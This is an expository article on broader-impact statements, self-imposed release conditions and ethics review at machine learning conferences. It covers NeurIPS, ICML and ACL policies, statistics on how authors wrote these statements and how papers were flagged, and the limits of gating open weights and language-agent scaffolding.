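# Broader-impact statements and self-imposed release conditions in machine learning research

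## What an impact statement and a release condition are

Besides a paper, a machine learning project may produce a trained model, the code that trained it, a dataset or a running service, and other people can use any of these for purposes their makers did not intend. Two practices have developed in response. An impact statement, also called a broader-impact statement, is a passage in a paper or an answer on a submission form about the good and harm the work could do in society. A release condition is a requirement that authors or developers set themselves, either to meet before they share their work or as a term of sharing it. For example, they might promise to test a model first or to give it only to approved applicants. Authors often put both in the same paragraph, where readers can easily mistake a description of possible effects for a commitment, or a commitment for a description.

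### What a project can release

An "artefact" is anything a project can release: model weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves), code, data, prompts, or access to a running system. Authors can decide about each one separately. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, gives examples in its guidance on publication. A team can publish a small dataset so that others can check its results, but keep the full training set private. It can share code that trains a model on one graphics processor, but withhold the code that spreads training over hundreds. It can also keep everything on its own servers and offer an interface that limits the number of requests.

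In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) sorts artefacts by what a recipient can do with them. Access to the model lets people query or adapt it. Documentation of the training data and past evaluations helps them judge its risks. Training code and configuration settings help them rebuild it. These categories overlap, so a promise to withhold the weights protects little if the paper, code and data together allow a well-funded group to train an equivalent model.

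### What a language agent adds

A language model takes in text and produces text. A language agent is a language model connected to tools and memory so that it can take several steps towards a goal with little supervision. The code and prompts that connect them are called scaffolding. In a simple design, the scaffolding sends the model a goal and a list of available tools, runs any command in the reply, sends back the result, and repeats until the task is finished or a limit is reached.

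The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, distinguishes releasing a model from deploying a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Research on agents often involves both. A university group that builds an agent on a company's model may own only the scaffolding, so it can't make promises about the model.

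Agents can also cause harm more directly. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that agents differ from earlier generative models because they can act and directly affect the systems they connect to. A chatbot's bad advice has no effect until a person follows it, but an agent with access to a mailbox can send a harmful message itself, even during an experiment, before anyone has released anything.

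Testing a model gives only weak assurance about an agent built on it, which complicates any promise to test. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model's answers to questions may not predict what such an agent will do, because the two differ in their inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing. The paper concedes that its evidence is preliminary. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) studies the same problem experimentally by comparing six models that answer largely the same items directly and through three scaffolds. It also cites work by Yin and colleagues on 750 embodied tasks, in which the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of underlying model did.

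### Why nobody can recall open weights

Open weights are model parameters that anyone can download and run. The developer cannot later withdraw access, because each download puts a complete copy on someone else's machine, and that copy remains even if the developer deletes the original file. When a developer hosts a model instead, every request passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can log or refuse it, block the user, or switch off the service.

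*Beyond the binary*, a report by the European think tank CFG, warns that recipients can also get past a model's built-in protections by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on data they choose. Restricting downloads to approved applicants gives only limited protection, since an approved person can pass the file on. Solaiman calls such gating unreliable as a technical mechanism, though still a barrier. She cites Stable Diffusion, an image generator, as an example of a release that did not go to plan. Stability AI first offered it in 2022 as a hosted service, intending to release the weights afterwards, but they leaked 12 days later.

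Releasing weights can still be reasonable. Outside researchers can study a downloaded model far more closely than a hosted one, and very large models need hardware that most people lack. Casper and colleagues also report estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, so withholding weights may only delay the risks rather than prevent them. But a developer can enforce a condition on hosted access for as long as the service runs, whereas a condition on open weights has to take effect almost entirely before the upload. Afterwards only licence terms remain, and a downloader can ignore those.

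### How the two practices began

In March 2018 the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, proposed a change to peer review in a blog post that was later reissued as a paper. *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021) compares computing research to a medical literature that reports the benefits of a treatment and ignores the side effects. It proposes that reviewers require papers and grant proposals to consider "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative", with evidence for each. As a first test of what is reasonable, it suggests that authors address any relevant harm that has already received significant media coverage.

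Hecht and colleagues gave the example of a proposal for robots that would automate home care for older adults. Such a proposal would normally describe lower costs but leave out the more than one million people who work in home care in the United States. Under the new rule, reviewers would reject it because this omission misrepresents its impacts. Researchers could still publish a paper if they admitted that it would probably do more harm than good, but Hecht and colleagues wanted hiring and promotion committees to hold a record of such projects against a researcher. They were stricter about grants because they thought taxpayers should not fund work that hurts them.

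One objection is that nobody can foresee how people will use a technology. Hecht and colleagues replied that authors already make forecasts when they claim benefits, so uncertainty is no excuse for leaving out the harms. This is a good argument against discussing only benefits, but a weaker answer to the worry about accuracy, since adding a speculative harm doesn't make the forecast more reliable. Hecht and colleagues also expected some authors to write boilerplate, and thought even that was better than saying nothing.

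The proposal contained no rule about release. Researchers whose work was likely to do net harm were to name the technologies, laws or other measures that could offset it. For instance, the inventor of a new system for online piecework should ideally design it to prevent low pay, but might instead argue for changes to minimum-wage law. So from the start, researchers could satisfy the request by recommending what other people should do.

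Impact statements drew attention to the question of release because they came at the end of a project. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began to require them in 2020. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) compared the new rule with older forms of oversight. Ethics boards and funders usually examine a project before it starts, whereas a conference receives a submission after the research is over. By then researchers can no longer choose a different experiment, but they may still be able to choose what to release and to whom.

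A separate debate had by then begun over exactly that choice, prompted in large part by OpenAI's decision in 2019 to release its language model GPT-2 in stages. Partnership on AI held two years of meetings on the subject and found researchers divided. Some regarded the consequences of their work as outside their remit, while others felt responsible and did not know what to do about it. The outcome was Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper with six recommendations for three groups:

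- Individual researchers should report more in their papers, including likely consequences and the computing power they used, and should make discussion of consequences a normal part of research.
- Research leaders should review consequences early in a project and commend people who point out harms.
- Conferences and journals should judge how well authors engage with consequences, and should set up a separate process to judge the risks themselves.

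The last of these recommendations links disclosure to release. Ordinary reviewers would assess only how carefully authors had thought about their work's impact. A panel with wider expertise would then consider how to publish papers that posed a significant risk safely, such as by redacting a part, releasing in stages or giving the code only to vetted people. Partnership on AI wanted to keep the two judgements separate because authors will be less frank about dangers if frankness can get a paper rejected. The same white paper acknowledges that its measures could create a false sense of security and that reviewers with the right expertise would be hard to find.

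### Prediction, advice and promise

Impact sections contain predictions, advice and promises. A prediction is a claim about what may happen, such as "this could be misused". Advice tells other people how to behave, such as "deployers should test". A promise commits the authors to something, such as "we will release only after testing". Only the promise is a release condition. If a prediction turns out to be wrong or deployers ignore the advice, the authors haven't broken a commitment.

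Recent papers on agents show how the three mix. *Agentick* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make sequences of decisions, predicts in its impact answer that such work risks accelerating autonomous systems without adequate oversight, and encourages developing them with safety in mind. It makes no promise. *MedEvoEval* (2026), which tests simulated doctor agents, warns that the benchmark alone should not justify autonomous use in clinics. This is sensible advice to hospitals and developers, but if one of them ignores it, the authors have broken no commitment.

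All three kinds appear in *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how agents behave under mounting difficulty. Its ethics statement includes a prediction that readers who mistake simulated behaviour for clinical readiness could enable unsafe uses, advice that stakeholders must still determine which actions an agent may take, and a promise that "We will release the 360 synthetic trajectories", along with code and analysis scripts, under applicable licences. An outsider can check whether the files appear, but this is a promise to share material. Apart from the licences and documentation, it places no limit on who gets the material and names nothing that must happen first. It is a release plan with minimal conditions, and a search of papers for "we will release" will find plans like it as well as real restrictions.

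### Five questions to put to a promise

Five questions help a reader judge how much a promise commits anyone to. They are an analytical tool, not an established checklist. A promise can be poor even when all five have answers, for instance if it sets a threshold that any model would pass.

1. **Who is bound?** In a paper, "we" means the authors. It may or may not include their employer, the website that hosts the files, or the colleague who takes over the project when a doctoral student leaves.
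2. **What triggers it?** The trigger may be a date, a test result or an outside event, such as another group coming close to publishing similar work. Without one, nobody can tell when the duty falls due.
3. **What must be done?** This covers the action itself, the artefact it concerns and the standard it must meet.
4. **What evidence will show it?** A test that leaves no public trace looks, from outside, the same as no test.
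5. **What follows if it is broken?** The consequence could be a withdrawn paper, a closed account or a breach of contract. It could also be nothing.

An invented but ordinary example is "We will share the agent with vetted researchers after safety testing." This sounds cautious and is clearly a promise, though it only partly specifies who is bound. It commits the authors, but if their company owns the code, a product manager who never signed the paper could release it next month.

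The trigger, "after safety testing", is weaker than it looks. It places sharing after the tests but requires no particular result, so the authors could run the tests, see the agent fail them and share it the next day without breaking their word. It also sets no deadline, so never sharing the agent would not clearly break the promise. And because the sentence does not say "only", it does not strictly rule out giving the agent to other people sooner.

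The authors' obligations are even vaguer. "The agent" could mean the model weights, the scaffolding, both together, or an account on a server. "Safety testing" could mean an afternoon of asking the bare model questions, or weeks of trials with the tools switched on. "Vetted" doesn't specify who does the vetting or against what standard. This matters because, as Partnership on AI points out, anyone can claim to be a researcher working on defences, and checking such claims takes resources.

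The sentence does not mention any form of evidence, such as a test report, a list of approved recipients or an outside witness. It also does not mention a penalty, and if "share" means sending files, the authors would have no way to get them back from a recipient who misused them.

A fuller version might read: "Our laboratory will host the agent and will not distribute its weights or scaffolding. We will open accounts only after the complete agent, with its tools connected, has gone through 500 test tasks without contacting an outside system. The university's ethics board will approve each applicant, publish the test logs and close the account of anyone who breaks the terms." This wording settles most of what the short version leaves open. It also requires more of the laboratory, which has to run a server and persuade a board to take on the work. The board can punish a user who breaks the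 terms, but the text still sets no penalty for the laboratory if it opens the accounts early.

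## What authors write when a venue asks about impact

In its 2020 call for papers, NeurIPS asked authors for a statement of their work's potential broader impact, including its ethical aspects and future consequences, and told them to cover both good and bad outcomes. The instruction did not mention release. The statement did not count towards the page limit, so authors could write as much as they liked, and those with very theoretical work could write that the question did not apply.

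Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, point out that NeurIPS gave conflicting instructions about whether the statement could affect a paper's acceptance. Its list of frequently asked questions ruled out rejecting a paper "solely on the basis of the Broader Impact Statement", while its call for papers warned that a submission could be rejected "for ethical considerations". The two can be reconciled, since a conference could reject a paper for what the researchers did and still ignore how well they wrote about it. But reviewers could also flag a paper for a separate ethics assessment, and a candid statement might prompt them to do so. Partnership on AI worried that this risk would discourage frankness. According to Prunkl and colleagues, NeurIPS rejected four of the 13 papers that it sent to ethics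 advisers that year, though they do not say whether ethics was the reason.

### What the 2020 statements contain

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. To count the authors who had declined to write one, they treated anything over 60 words as an attempt and read the 361 shorter statements. They classed 185, or 10% of the total, as opting out. These included 45 of the 74 statements they found ambiguous, one of which said only that a method "brings risk". Counting none or all of the ambiguous statements as opt-outs would give a rate of about 7% or 11%, so the judgement calls make little difference to the result.

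The subject of the paper mattered far more:

| Subject area | Opted out | Mean length (words) |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

Three-quarters of the theory papers made a real attempt at an impact statement even though NeurIPS had excused very theoretical work, which suggests that not everyone did the minimum. Most statements were still short, with a mean of 169 words, or about one paragraph, and a median of 138. NeurIPS had pointed authors to a 191-word example, which some may have used as a guide.

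To see whether authors favoured good news, Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative". The average statement had 4.6 positive terms and 3.6 negative ones, and one statement in five had no negative terms. They call this a crude proxy. The count misses benefits and harms described in other words, such as a claim that a method could help hospitals or a mention of surveillance, so the error could run in either direction.

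Nanayakkara and colleagues examined what authors argued, which word counts can't show. They read 300 of the statements in random order and grouped passages by theme, stopping when further statements added little. Efficiency was the most common theme, at 30%, followed by bias at 24%, robustness and reliability at 21%, and privacy at 19%. Only 6% discussed jobs or productivity, and 6% discussed effects on the media, mainly misinformation. Authors often presented efficiency as good in itself, without explaining who would benefit, and some listed technical merits as impacts.

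A few statements were specific. Mate and colleagues, who had designed a planning algorithm with uses in community health work, warned that its ability to plan for thousands of cases at once might encourage health services to replace workers with automated calls and texts. Hecht and colleagues had asked for this kind of admission, using the example of an imagined proposal for home-care robots that didn't mention care workers.

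Other authors wrote very little. Some repeated the sentence NeurIPS had offered theorists, saying that their work had no foreseeable societal consequence. Some listed benefits and conceded in a final line that any method of this kind could have military uses. Biggs and colleagues, who worked on fitting 3D human models to images, reasoned that they were unlikely to make misuse easier because they had improved an existing capability. That may well be true of their paper, but nearly every paper improves on something that already exists, so the same argument would excuse a long series of papers that together made misuse much easier.

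Authors recommended actions to others more often than they committed to acting themselves. In 24% of the statements, they indicated who might act on a recommendation, such as engineers, companies, policymakers or other researchers. In 7%, they made a recommendation without indicating who might act on it. Some authors volunteered to do something themselves, such as taking part in policy discussions.

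### How long it took them

For their 2020 workshop paper *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to NeurIPS that year. Ashurst and colleagues report that the vast majority spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half spent less than one. Only 16% sought outside help, which would be eight people if everyone answered. Nanayakkara and colleagues add that respondents found the statement a burden, were confused about how reviewers would assess it, and wanted examples to follow.

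A survey of 50 people cannot give precise rates for a conference with thousands of authors, but its results fit the length of the statements. They are also easy to explain, since a researcher close to a deadline gains more from another experiment than from a paragraph that probably won't affect the decision. NeurIPS had removed one disincentive by exempting the section from the page limit, but it offered no reward for writing the section well.

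Timing made things worse, because NeurIPS announced the requirement when many projects were already well advanced. The wording of the statements suggests to Nanayakkara and colleagues that most authors wrote them near the end of their projects. Some authors probably wrote theirs after their papers were accepted, since about 9% of submissions had no impact section and NeurIPS required one in the final version of every accepted paper.

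### From a section to a checklist

NeurIPS dropped the mandatory section after one year. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) explains that authors had wanted both more guidance and more flexibility. The organisers replaced the section with a list of questions about reproducibility, limitations, research ethics and societal impact, which authors had to answer with "yes", "no" or "n/a". One question was "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could put the discussion wherever it fitted best. The organisers did not treat a "no" as a ground for rejection, and reviewers were to reward candour about harms instead of punishing it.

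The new rule also counted text about harm towards the page limit, so including it took space from the rest of the paper. The organisers raised the limit from eight pages to nine to make room, but Ashurst and colleagues note that authors could use the extra page for something else.

Many authors stopped writing about impact once they had a choice. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 of them, or 33%. The year before, about 90% of papers had contained at least an attempt. The search could have missed authors who used other words, so the team read 12 of the 1,566 papers it had passed over and found no missed discussion. A sample that small leaves open a miss rate of up to about 22%, which would raise the true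 share to roughly 48%, far below the previous year's figure.

The drop between the two years may not be due entirely to the end of the requirement, because NeurIPS changed the page rule and the focus on negative impacts at the same time. Its size still suggests that more authors write statements when they have to. It doesn't show that the additional statements of 2020 were worth having, since authors who stop writing them once they are optional probably had the least to say.

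### Whom authors hold responsible

Liu and colleagues then examined a random sample of 231 of the 2021 statements to see who authors thought would cause harm and who should prevent it. Authors often attributed harm to something other than their own work. They cited malicious users in 14% of the statements, people who might apply the method in the wrong setting in 18%, and biased or otherwise flawed input in others. (The paper gives this last figure as both 14% and 23 statements, but 23 of 231 is 10%.) In 8% they wrote that theoretical work has no societal impact. More than a third of the statements discussed benefits, although NeurIPS had asked about harms.

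Liu and colleagues describe three groups to whom authors passed the job of dealing with harm, without counting how often each came up:

- Practitioners were to be careful when they applied the method, usually with little guidance on what careful use would involve.
- The subfield as a whole was to deal with problems that the paper merely shared. One team working on clustering, which means sorting data into groups, observed that such methods have known issues with fairness and privacy and that its own work added no new ones.
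- Future researchers were to study the problem further before anyone put the method to practical use.

Some of this is fair, because a theorist who improves a clustering algorithm can't know whether a hospital or a police force will use it, but the people who install it there will. Those people still need useful information, such as the conditions under which the method fails. A general request for caution doesn't give them that.

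NeurIPS asked authors to discuss how to mitigate any harm they identified. Only 11% of the statements proposed a way to do so, and five (2.2%) described something the authors had already done. In one of the five, a team working on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, acknowledged that training them harms the environment and offered a faster approximation algorithm in response. The algorithm may reduce that harm, but faster algorithms are a standard contribution to machine learning, and the team might have developed this one even if nobody had asked about harm.

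Liu and colleagues probably counted restricting a release as a way to mitigate harm. If so, at most 31 of the 231 statements (13%) included a release condition, though authors may have made such promises elsewhere in their papers.

### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS still uses a *paper information checklist*, and under the current guidelines organisers reject a paper without review if its authors leave the checklist out. The 2026 template includes the checklist, which doesn't count towards the nine-page limit. According to the 2024 template, answering "no" or "n/a" was not, in general, a reason for rejection. *Mutual Information Based Re-Trainability Preservation for Pruning and Feature Selection* (2024) still contains the template's whole block of instructions, including the line telling authors to delete it. This slip illustrates how easily a busy author can complete the form without paying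 it much attention, though it doesn't prove anything about how carefully these authors had thought about harm.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has narrowed what it expects of authors. In its earlier policy, *Publication Ethics*, ICML expected authors to explain their reasoning and "potential mitigations" whenever their methods, application or data carried risks. The 2026 version, *Research Ethics*, covers risks "directly associated" with the work. Authors must make a reasonable effort to identify these risks and discuss them thoughtfully, whereas ICML now strongly encourages mitigation where feasible. Authors need not deal comprehensively with speculative uses of general-purpose methods.

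A good argument for the narrower rule is that theorists who have to speculate about distant applications often produce very little, as the 2020 statements suggest. But the rule is hard to apply to agents, because many are general-purpose by design. If a team builds an agent that can operate any website, someone could use it for fraud, and it is unclear whether that risk is directly associated with the method or speculative. The authors make that judgement first, and they have an interest in the answer.

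ICML's paper template also supplies a stock sentence for authors who see no consequence that needs highlighting. This saves time when a paper proves a narrow theorem, but readers can't tell whether an author considered the paper's consequences before using the sentence.

Outsiders can now see more of the process. In 2021 NeurIPS encouraged authors whose papers were accepted to publish their checklist answers, but did not require it. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) made publication compulsory for language processing conferences, starting with EMNLP that year. ICML goes further in 2026 by publishing each accepted paper's original submission alongside its reviews and final version, so anyone can check whether authors changed their impact statement after reviewers read it.

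### Where the rules mention release

The checklists linked impact to release from the start. The NeurIPS (2021) author guidelines listed gated release, meaning access for approved applicants only, among the mitigations that authors might discuss. The ACL Rolling Review checklist, which draws heavily on the NeurIPS checklist, includes the same suggestion.

The NeurIPS Code of Ethics, which NeurIPS reprints in its 2026 handbook, makes the suggestion an expectation. Under the heading "Responsible release and publication strategy", it states that models with a high risk of misuse "should be released with necessary safeguards to allow for controlled use of the model", for example by requiring users to follow a code of conduct before they get access.

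This comes closer to a release condition than anything in the 2020 instructions, but it lets authors decide whether the risk is high and which safeguards are necessary. The example also offers little protection once people can download the weights.

The Code also has provisions that favor release. Authors should make code, weights and settings accessible for outside examination, and every submission needs enough information for others to reproduce its results. Both demands are reasonable, but a team that withholds its weights for safety may make its claims harder to check, and the Code has no rule for deciding whether safety or openness takes priority. It is flexible about reproduction, since a description of the computing resources or other details may be enough in some cases.

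The checklist applies the same idea to individual papers through a question headed "Safeguards". Authors must indicate whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as pretrained models, image generators and scraped datasets (data collected automatically from websites). A reviewer can tell from the paper alone whether it describes safeguards, but someone would have to examine the release to find out whether they exist and work, and the release may not happen until months after the review.

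### When "n/a" is the right answer for an agent

Agents fit these examples badly. A university group that builds scaffolding around a company's model releases code, but it usually hasn't trained a model or scraped any data. Its members may find that none of the examples matches their work and answer "n/a".

Authors who answer that a question about safeguards does not apply to their paper are sometimes right. If an agent plays text adventures inside a simulator and the code does nothing useful outside it, there is little to misuse, and a paragraph on safeguards would be padding. The same answer is much harder to defend for scaffolding that enables a model to find and exploit weaknesses in websites. The company behind the model may block some harmful requests, but a user could remove that protection by connecting the same code to an open-weight model. In this case the scaffolding is the artefact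 with a high risk of misuse, even though the question refers to data and models.

A better test than the list of examples is what a stranger could do with the released files that would have been difficult without them. If the stranger could do very little, "n/a" is accurate. If the possibilities are worrying and the authors have taken no precautions, the accurate answer is "no". Beygelzimer and colleagues told authors in 2021 that "yes" was generally preferable to "no", but presented "n/a" simply as the answer for questions that did not apply. This gives authors a reason to avoid "no", and those who are unsure will naturally prefer "n/a" because they admit nothing by choosing it.

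A "yes" can be just as uninformative for an agent if it concerns only the model. For instance, the company's filters may stop the model from writing an abusive message while the scaffolding still lets it delete files or spend money. A useful answer would describe the agent's default settings, such as whether it runs in an isolated environment and whether a person must approve irreversible actions. It would also mention that users can change these defaults in code they have downloaded.

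### Reflection or formality

Prunkl and colleagues saw four possible benefits in impact statements. Researchers, who know the limits of their own methods, could anticipate uses and failures early. Policymakers and other researchers could then act before a technology had spread. Authors might also reflect on what they chose to study. The statements could also help people coordinate by showing where researchers agreed or disagreed about a risk.

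There is some evidence that impact statements help with reflection and coordination. In Abuhamad and Rheault's survey, some researchers who supported the requirement considered the thinking it involved to be its most valuable part. The collected statements also give a rough picture of what the field worries about. In 2020, bias and privacy were familiar concerns, while relatively few authors mentioned jobs or misinformation. Even if most individual statements are forgettable, this picture is useful for deciding where researchers need help.

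The best case for the 2020 rule is its longest statement, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3. The statement ran to 4,337 words, about 26 times the average, and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of the paper's authors worked mainly on this analysis, and the paper credited them for it. The paper also won one of the conference's best-paper awards, so a long discussion of harm evidently did not ruin its chances. But OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages the year before and already had reason to study misuse, so it might have written much of this without the rule. Few university groups could assign several people to such an analysis.

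It is much harder to show that a statement changed anyone's research. In 2021, Nanayakkara and colleagues thought it was too early to tell. They suggested interviewing authors and checking whether the concerns in one year's statements influenced the next year's work. Both would be better tests than measuring length or counting words, because an author could write an excellent statement without changing their research.

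Critics regard impact statements as a formality. Prunkl and colleagues warned that a separate section could teach researchers to treat ethics as a requirement to satisfy after finishing the research, and that an optimistic statement might give readers a false sense of security. UK Research and Innovation, a public funding body, had already removed a similar section from its grant applications because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project itself.

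Better feedback might help authors. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes a trial in which a language model commented on authors' answers to the NeurIPS checklist, usually making four to six points on each question. Afterwards, 35 survey respondents described specific changes to their papers. Of 52 respondents, 20 found the comments inaccurate and 14 found them too strict. The trial cannot establish that the tool caused the changes. The changes also may not have concerned harm, since many of the checklist's 15 questions were about matters such as reproducibility.

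Another proposal is to ask researchers earlier, while they can still alter their plans. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British pilot, studied by Owen and Goldberg, that required applicants for nanoscience grants to list the environmental, health and societal effects their projects might have. Most wrote about minor risks such as laboratory safety. Very few addressed environmental effects, and none addressed future effects on society. In interviews, applicants said they lacked guidance and felt out of their depth. So asking early was not enough by itself. The applicants who considered larger effects had brought specialists from other disciplines into their projects.

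## Ethics review at conferences and funders

A conference can require researchers to address a concern about their paper because it decides whether to accept the paper. A funder can impose a similar requirement before the research starts because it decides whether to fund the work. In either case, someone has to notice the problem, judge that it matters, and withhold acceptance or funding until the researchers respond.

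### How a concern becomes a condition

The process starts with an ethics flag, a reviewer's mark that a submission needs a separate ethics review. On the ICML 2026 review form, which appears in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), the flag is an optional tick box. A reviewer who ticks it can name the expertise the ethics reviewer should have, such as privacy or legal compliance, and can explain the concern in an optional text box.

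*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-documented account of what happens after a paper is flagged. An algorithm matched each flagged paper with two ethics reviewers from a pool of 105. The ethics reviewers wrote their reviews while the authors were answering the ordinary ones, then joined the discussion, where the authors could reply to them. Most concerns went no further, but serious ones went to the ethics chairs and the program chairs, who run the review process. They could accept the paper, reject it or accept it conditionally, meaning that acceptance took effect only if the authors made stated changes before the deadline for the final version.

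Authors have to address an ethics concern only at this last stage. Until then they can ignore it, and they replied to only 140 of the 452 ethics reviews (31%). Ethics reviewers rarely decide anything themselves. NeurIPS (2026) tells volunteer ethics reviewers that papers are accepted or rejected only through the main review process. At FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, the program chairs confirm a concern before they bring in extra reviewers.

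This procedure can produce release conditions. The NeurIPS ethics reviewers often asked only for more discussion of a problem, but they sometimes recommended further experiments, a different dataset or limits on who could obtain the data and code. If the chairs adopt a recommendation to limit access, the authors have to restrict their release to publish. Bengio and colleagues do not say how many of that year's conditions concerned release.

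### What NeurIPS found in 2021

Reviewers flagged 265 of the 9,122 submissions (2.9%). The chairs conditionally accepted eight papers, all of which eventually got in, and rejected one on ethical grounds. A separate track for datasets joined the process late, and its organisers rejected one of ten flagged papers partly for ethical reasons.

About one submission in a thousand in the main track faced a binding decision about ethics. The organisers wanted the process to educate authors rather than police them, so the low number is not a failure on their terms. All eight conditional papers met their conditions, but this is less impressive because the chairs set conditions only where they thought the authors could meet them in time. They rejected the ninth paper because they thought its authors could not.

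The ethics reviewers often disagreed about whether a paper raised an ethical issue. Among papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers saw an issue in 39%, neither did in 35%, and they split on about 26%. They therefore agreed about three-quarters of the time, whereas two people tossing coins would agree half the time. They disagreed more often about whether the authors had adequately acknowledged the issue, splitting on about 35% of the papers.

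Ordinary reviewers agreed far less about which papers to flag. That year NeurIPS sent each of 882 papers to two independent committees, as part of a wider experiment on the consistency of peer review. Reviewers flagged 23 of the original copies and 22 of the duplicates, but they flagged only three papers in both sets.

The two committees flagged 23 and 22 of the 882 papers, and three papers were flagged by both. Random flagging would have produced an expected overlap of about 0.6 papers, and an overlap of three or more only about 2% of the time, so the flags did reflect something about the papers. But the committees agreed on only 7% of the 42 papers that either one flagged. A flag on the original copy raised the chance of a flag on the duplicate from about 2.5% to 13%, so most flagged papers would not have been flagged by different reviewers. An overlap of three is too small for a precise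 estimate, but the rest of the conference shows the same pattern, with 97% of all flagged papers flagged by only one reviewer.

Reviewers flagged some papers by mistake, either because the results were badly presented or to report plagiarism, which the form wrongly listed as an ethics issue. They also missed papers they should have flagged, including some on generating faces and voices and some that used datasets whose creators had withdrawn them for ethical reasons. The organisers found these late in the process by searching the submissions for keywords. These omissions matter more than the disagreements among ethics reviewers, because ethics reviewers can't attach conditions to papers they never receive.

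NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. Some reviewers flagged papers they already disliked, so the lower rate doesn't show that ethical concerns led to rejections.

### Later rounds and other conferences

NeurIPS reviewers flagged 958 papers for ethics review in 2024, or 5.48% of submissions, up from 502 (3.77%) in 2023 (NeurIPS, 2024). For 2025, NeurIPS (2025) lists 641 ethics reviewers but does not report the number of flagged papers.

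The number of papers flagged for ethics review can overstate the number with ethical problems. In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) report 419 flagged papers in the main track. Reviewers had chosen no category of concern for 115 of them, so someone had to read each one to look for the problem, and 103 had no apparent ethical issue. Of the 81 flagged papers in the datasets track, 31 had confirmed issues. Two had minor issues, 25 had serious ones, and the ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for the other four. The track's chairs made the final decisions.

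Even the totals are uncertain. The 2022 report gives 500 flagged papers across the two tracks, but NeurIPS (2023) gives 474 for 2022, in a table marked preliminary. The same table shows flags for bias and discrimination rising from 47 in 2022 to 122 in 2023. NeurIPS describes this as nearly triple the rate, but it seems to have divided the 2023 count by the 2022 total. With the correct total, the share rose from 13% to 31%. A change in the form probably explains part of the rise, because reviewers had to name at least one area of concern in 2023, whereas in 2022 they left that field blank for 80 papers.

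Unexplained flags are also common in language processing. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for several conferences in that field, complains in its *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* that a "huge majority" of flags arrive without a justification.

Reviewers for NAACL, the North American computational linguistics conference, flagged 156 papers, about 8% of submissions, and 113 of these went on to the ethics committee, according to the conference's ethics chairs (NAACL, 2021). The chairs made recommendations on only the 30 papers that were not already likely to be rejected. They advised accepting 11 as they stood, accepting 15 conditionally and rejecting four.

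The program chairs count only seven conditional acceptances in *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021). They eventually accepted six of these papers and rejected one. The gap may be partly because the ethics chairs themselves handled the conditional papers in two smaller tracks, and some papers may have failed for other reasons. Most of the conditions asked authors to explain how they had treated human participants, what approval they had obtained, or whether they had followed the terms of the websites that supplied their data. Authors who had done the work properly could meet such a condition with a few paragraphs.

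Authors at ACL 2024 received their reviews before choosing whether to submit their papers to the conference itself. According to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), reviewers flagged 391 papers, of which 75 needed a full ethics review. Authors submitted 19 of the 24 papers with minor issues, but only seven of the 26 with serious ones. ACL accepted three of those seven, based on the authors' replies and the advice of senior area chairs. The report doesn't cover what happened to the other 19 papers with serious issues.

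ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences* lists a much harsher round at EMNLP 2020, with eight conditional acceptances and six rejections among 15 papers. The organisers brought in ethics chairs only after the ordinary reviews, so the chairs may have received only the worst cases. The table's NAACL entry also records the ethics chairs' recommendations rather than the final decisions, and the same could be true of the EMNLP entry.

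### Making every author write about ethics

Conferences can depend less on flags by requiring all authors to discuss ethics. USENIX Security, one of the four leading computer security conferences, did this in 2025. Hantke, Dralle and colleagues (2026) examine how the four conferences handle ethics in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, using 99 calls for papers and interviews with ten junior researchers and ten senior ones who had chaired part of a conference.

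The main argument for the rule came from an interviewee who said that the papers with the worst problems come from authors who don't realise that ethics applies to them. These authors will never write an optional section. More than half of the interviewees said that writing about ethics helped them reflect, and one had thought about it more for USENIX Security in 2025 than for any other conference. Authors also get an extra page for the section, so it takes no space from the rest of the paper.

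Many people nevertheless disliked the rule. One program chair said "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", mainly because the organisers enforced it by rejecting papers without review. The first submission round had a rejection rate of over 20%, which Hantke and colleagues attribute primarily to missing ethics sections. Six interviewees thought some work, such as cryptography, didn't need an in-depth discussion of ethics. Two junior researchers said they copied wording from other papers or had a language model write the section. A senior colleague compared the rule to strict password policies, which lead people to reuse weak passwords.

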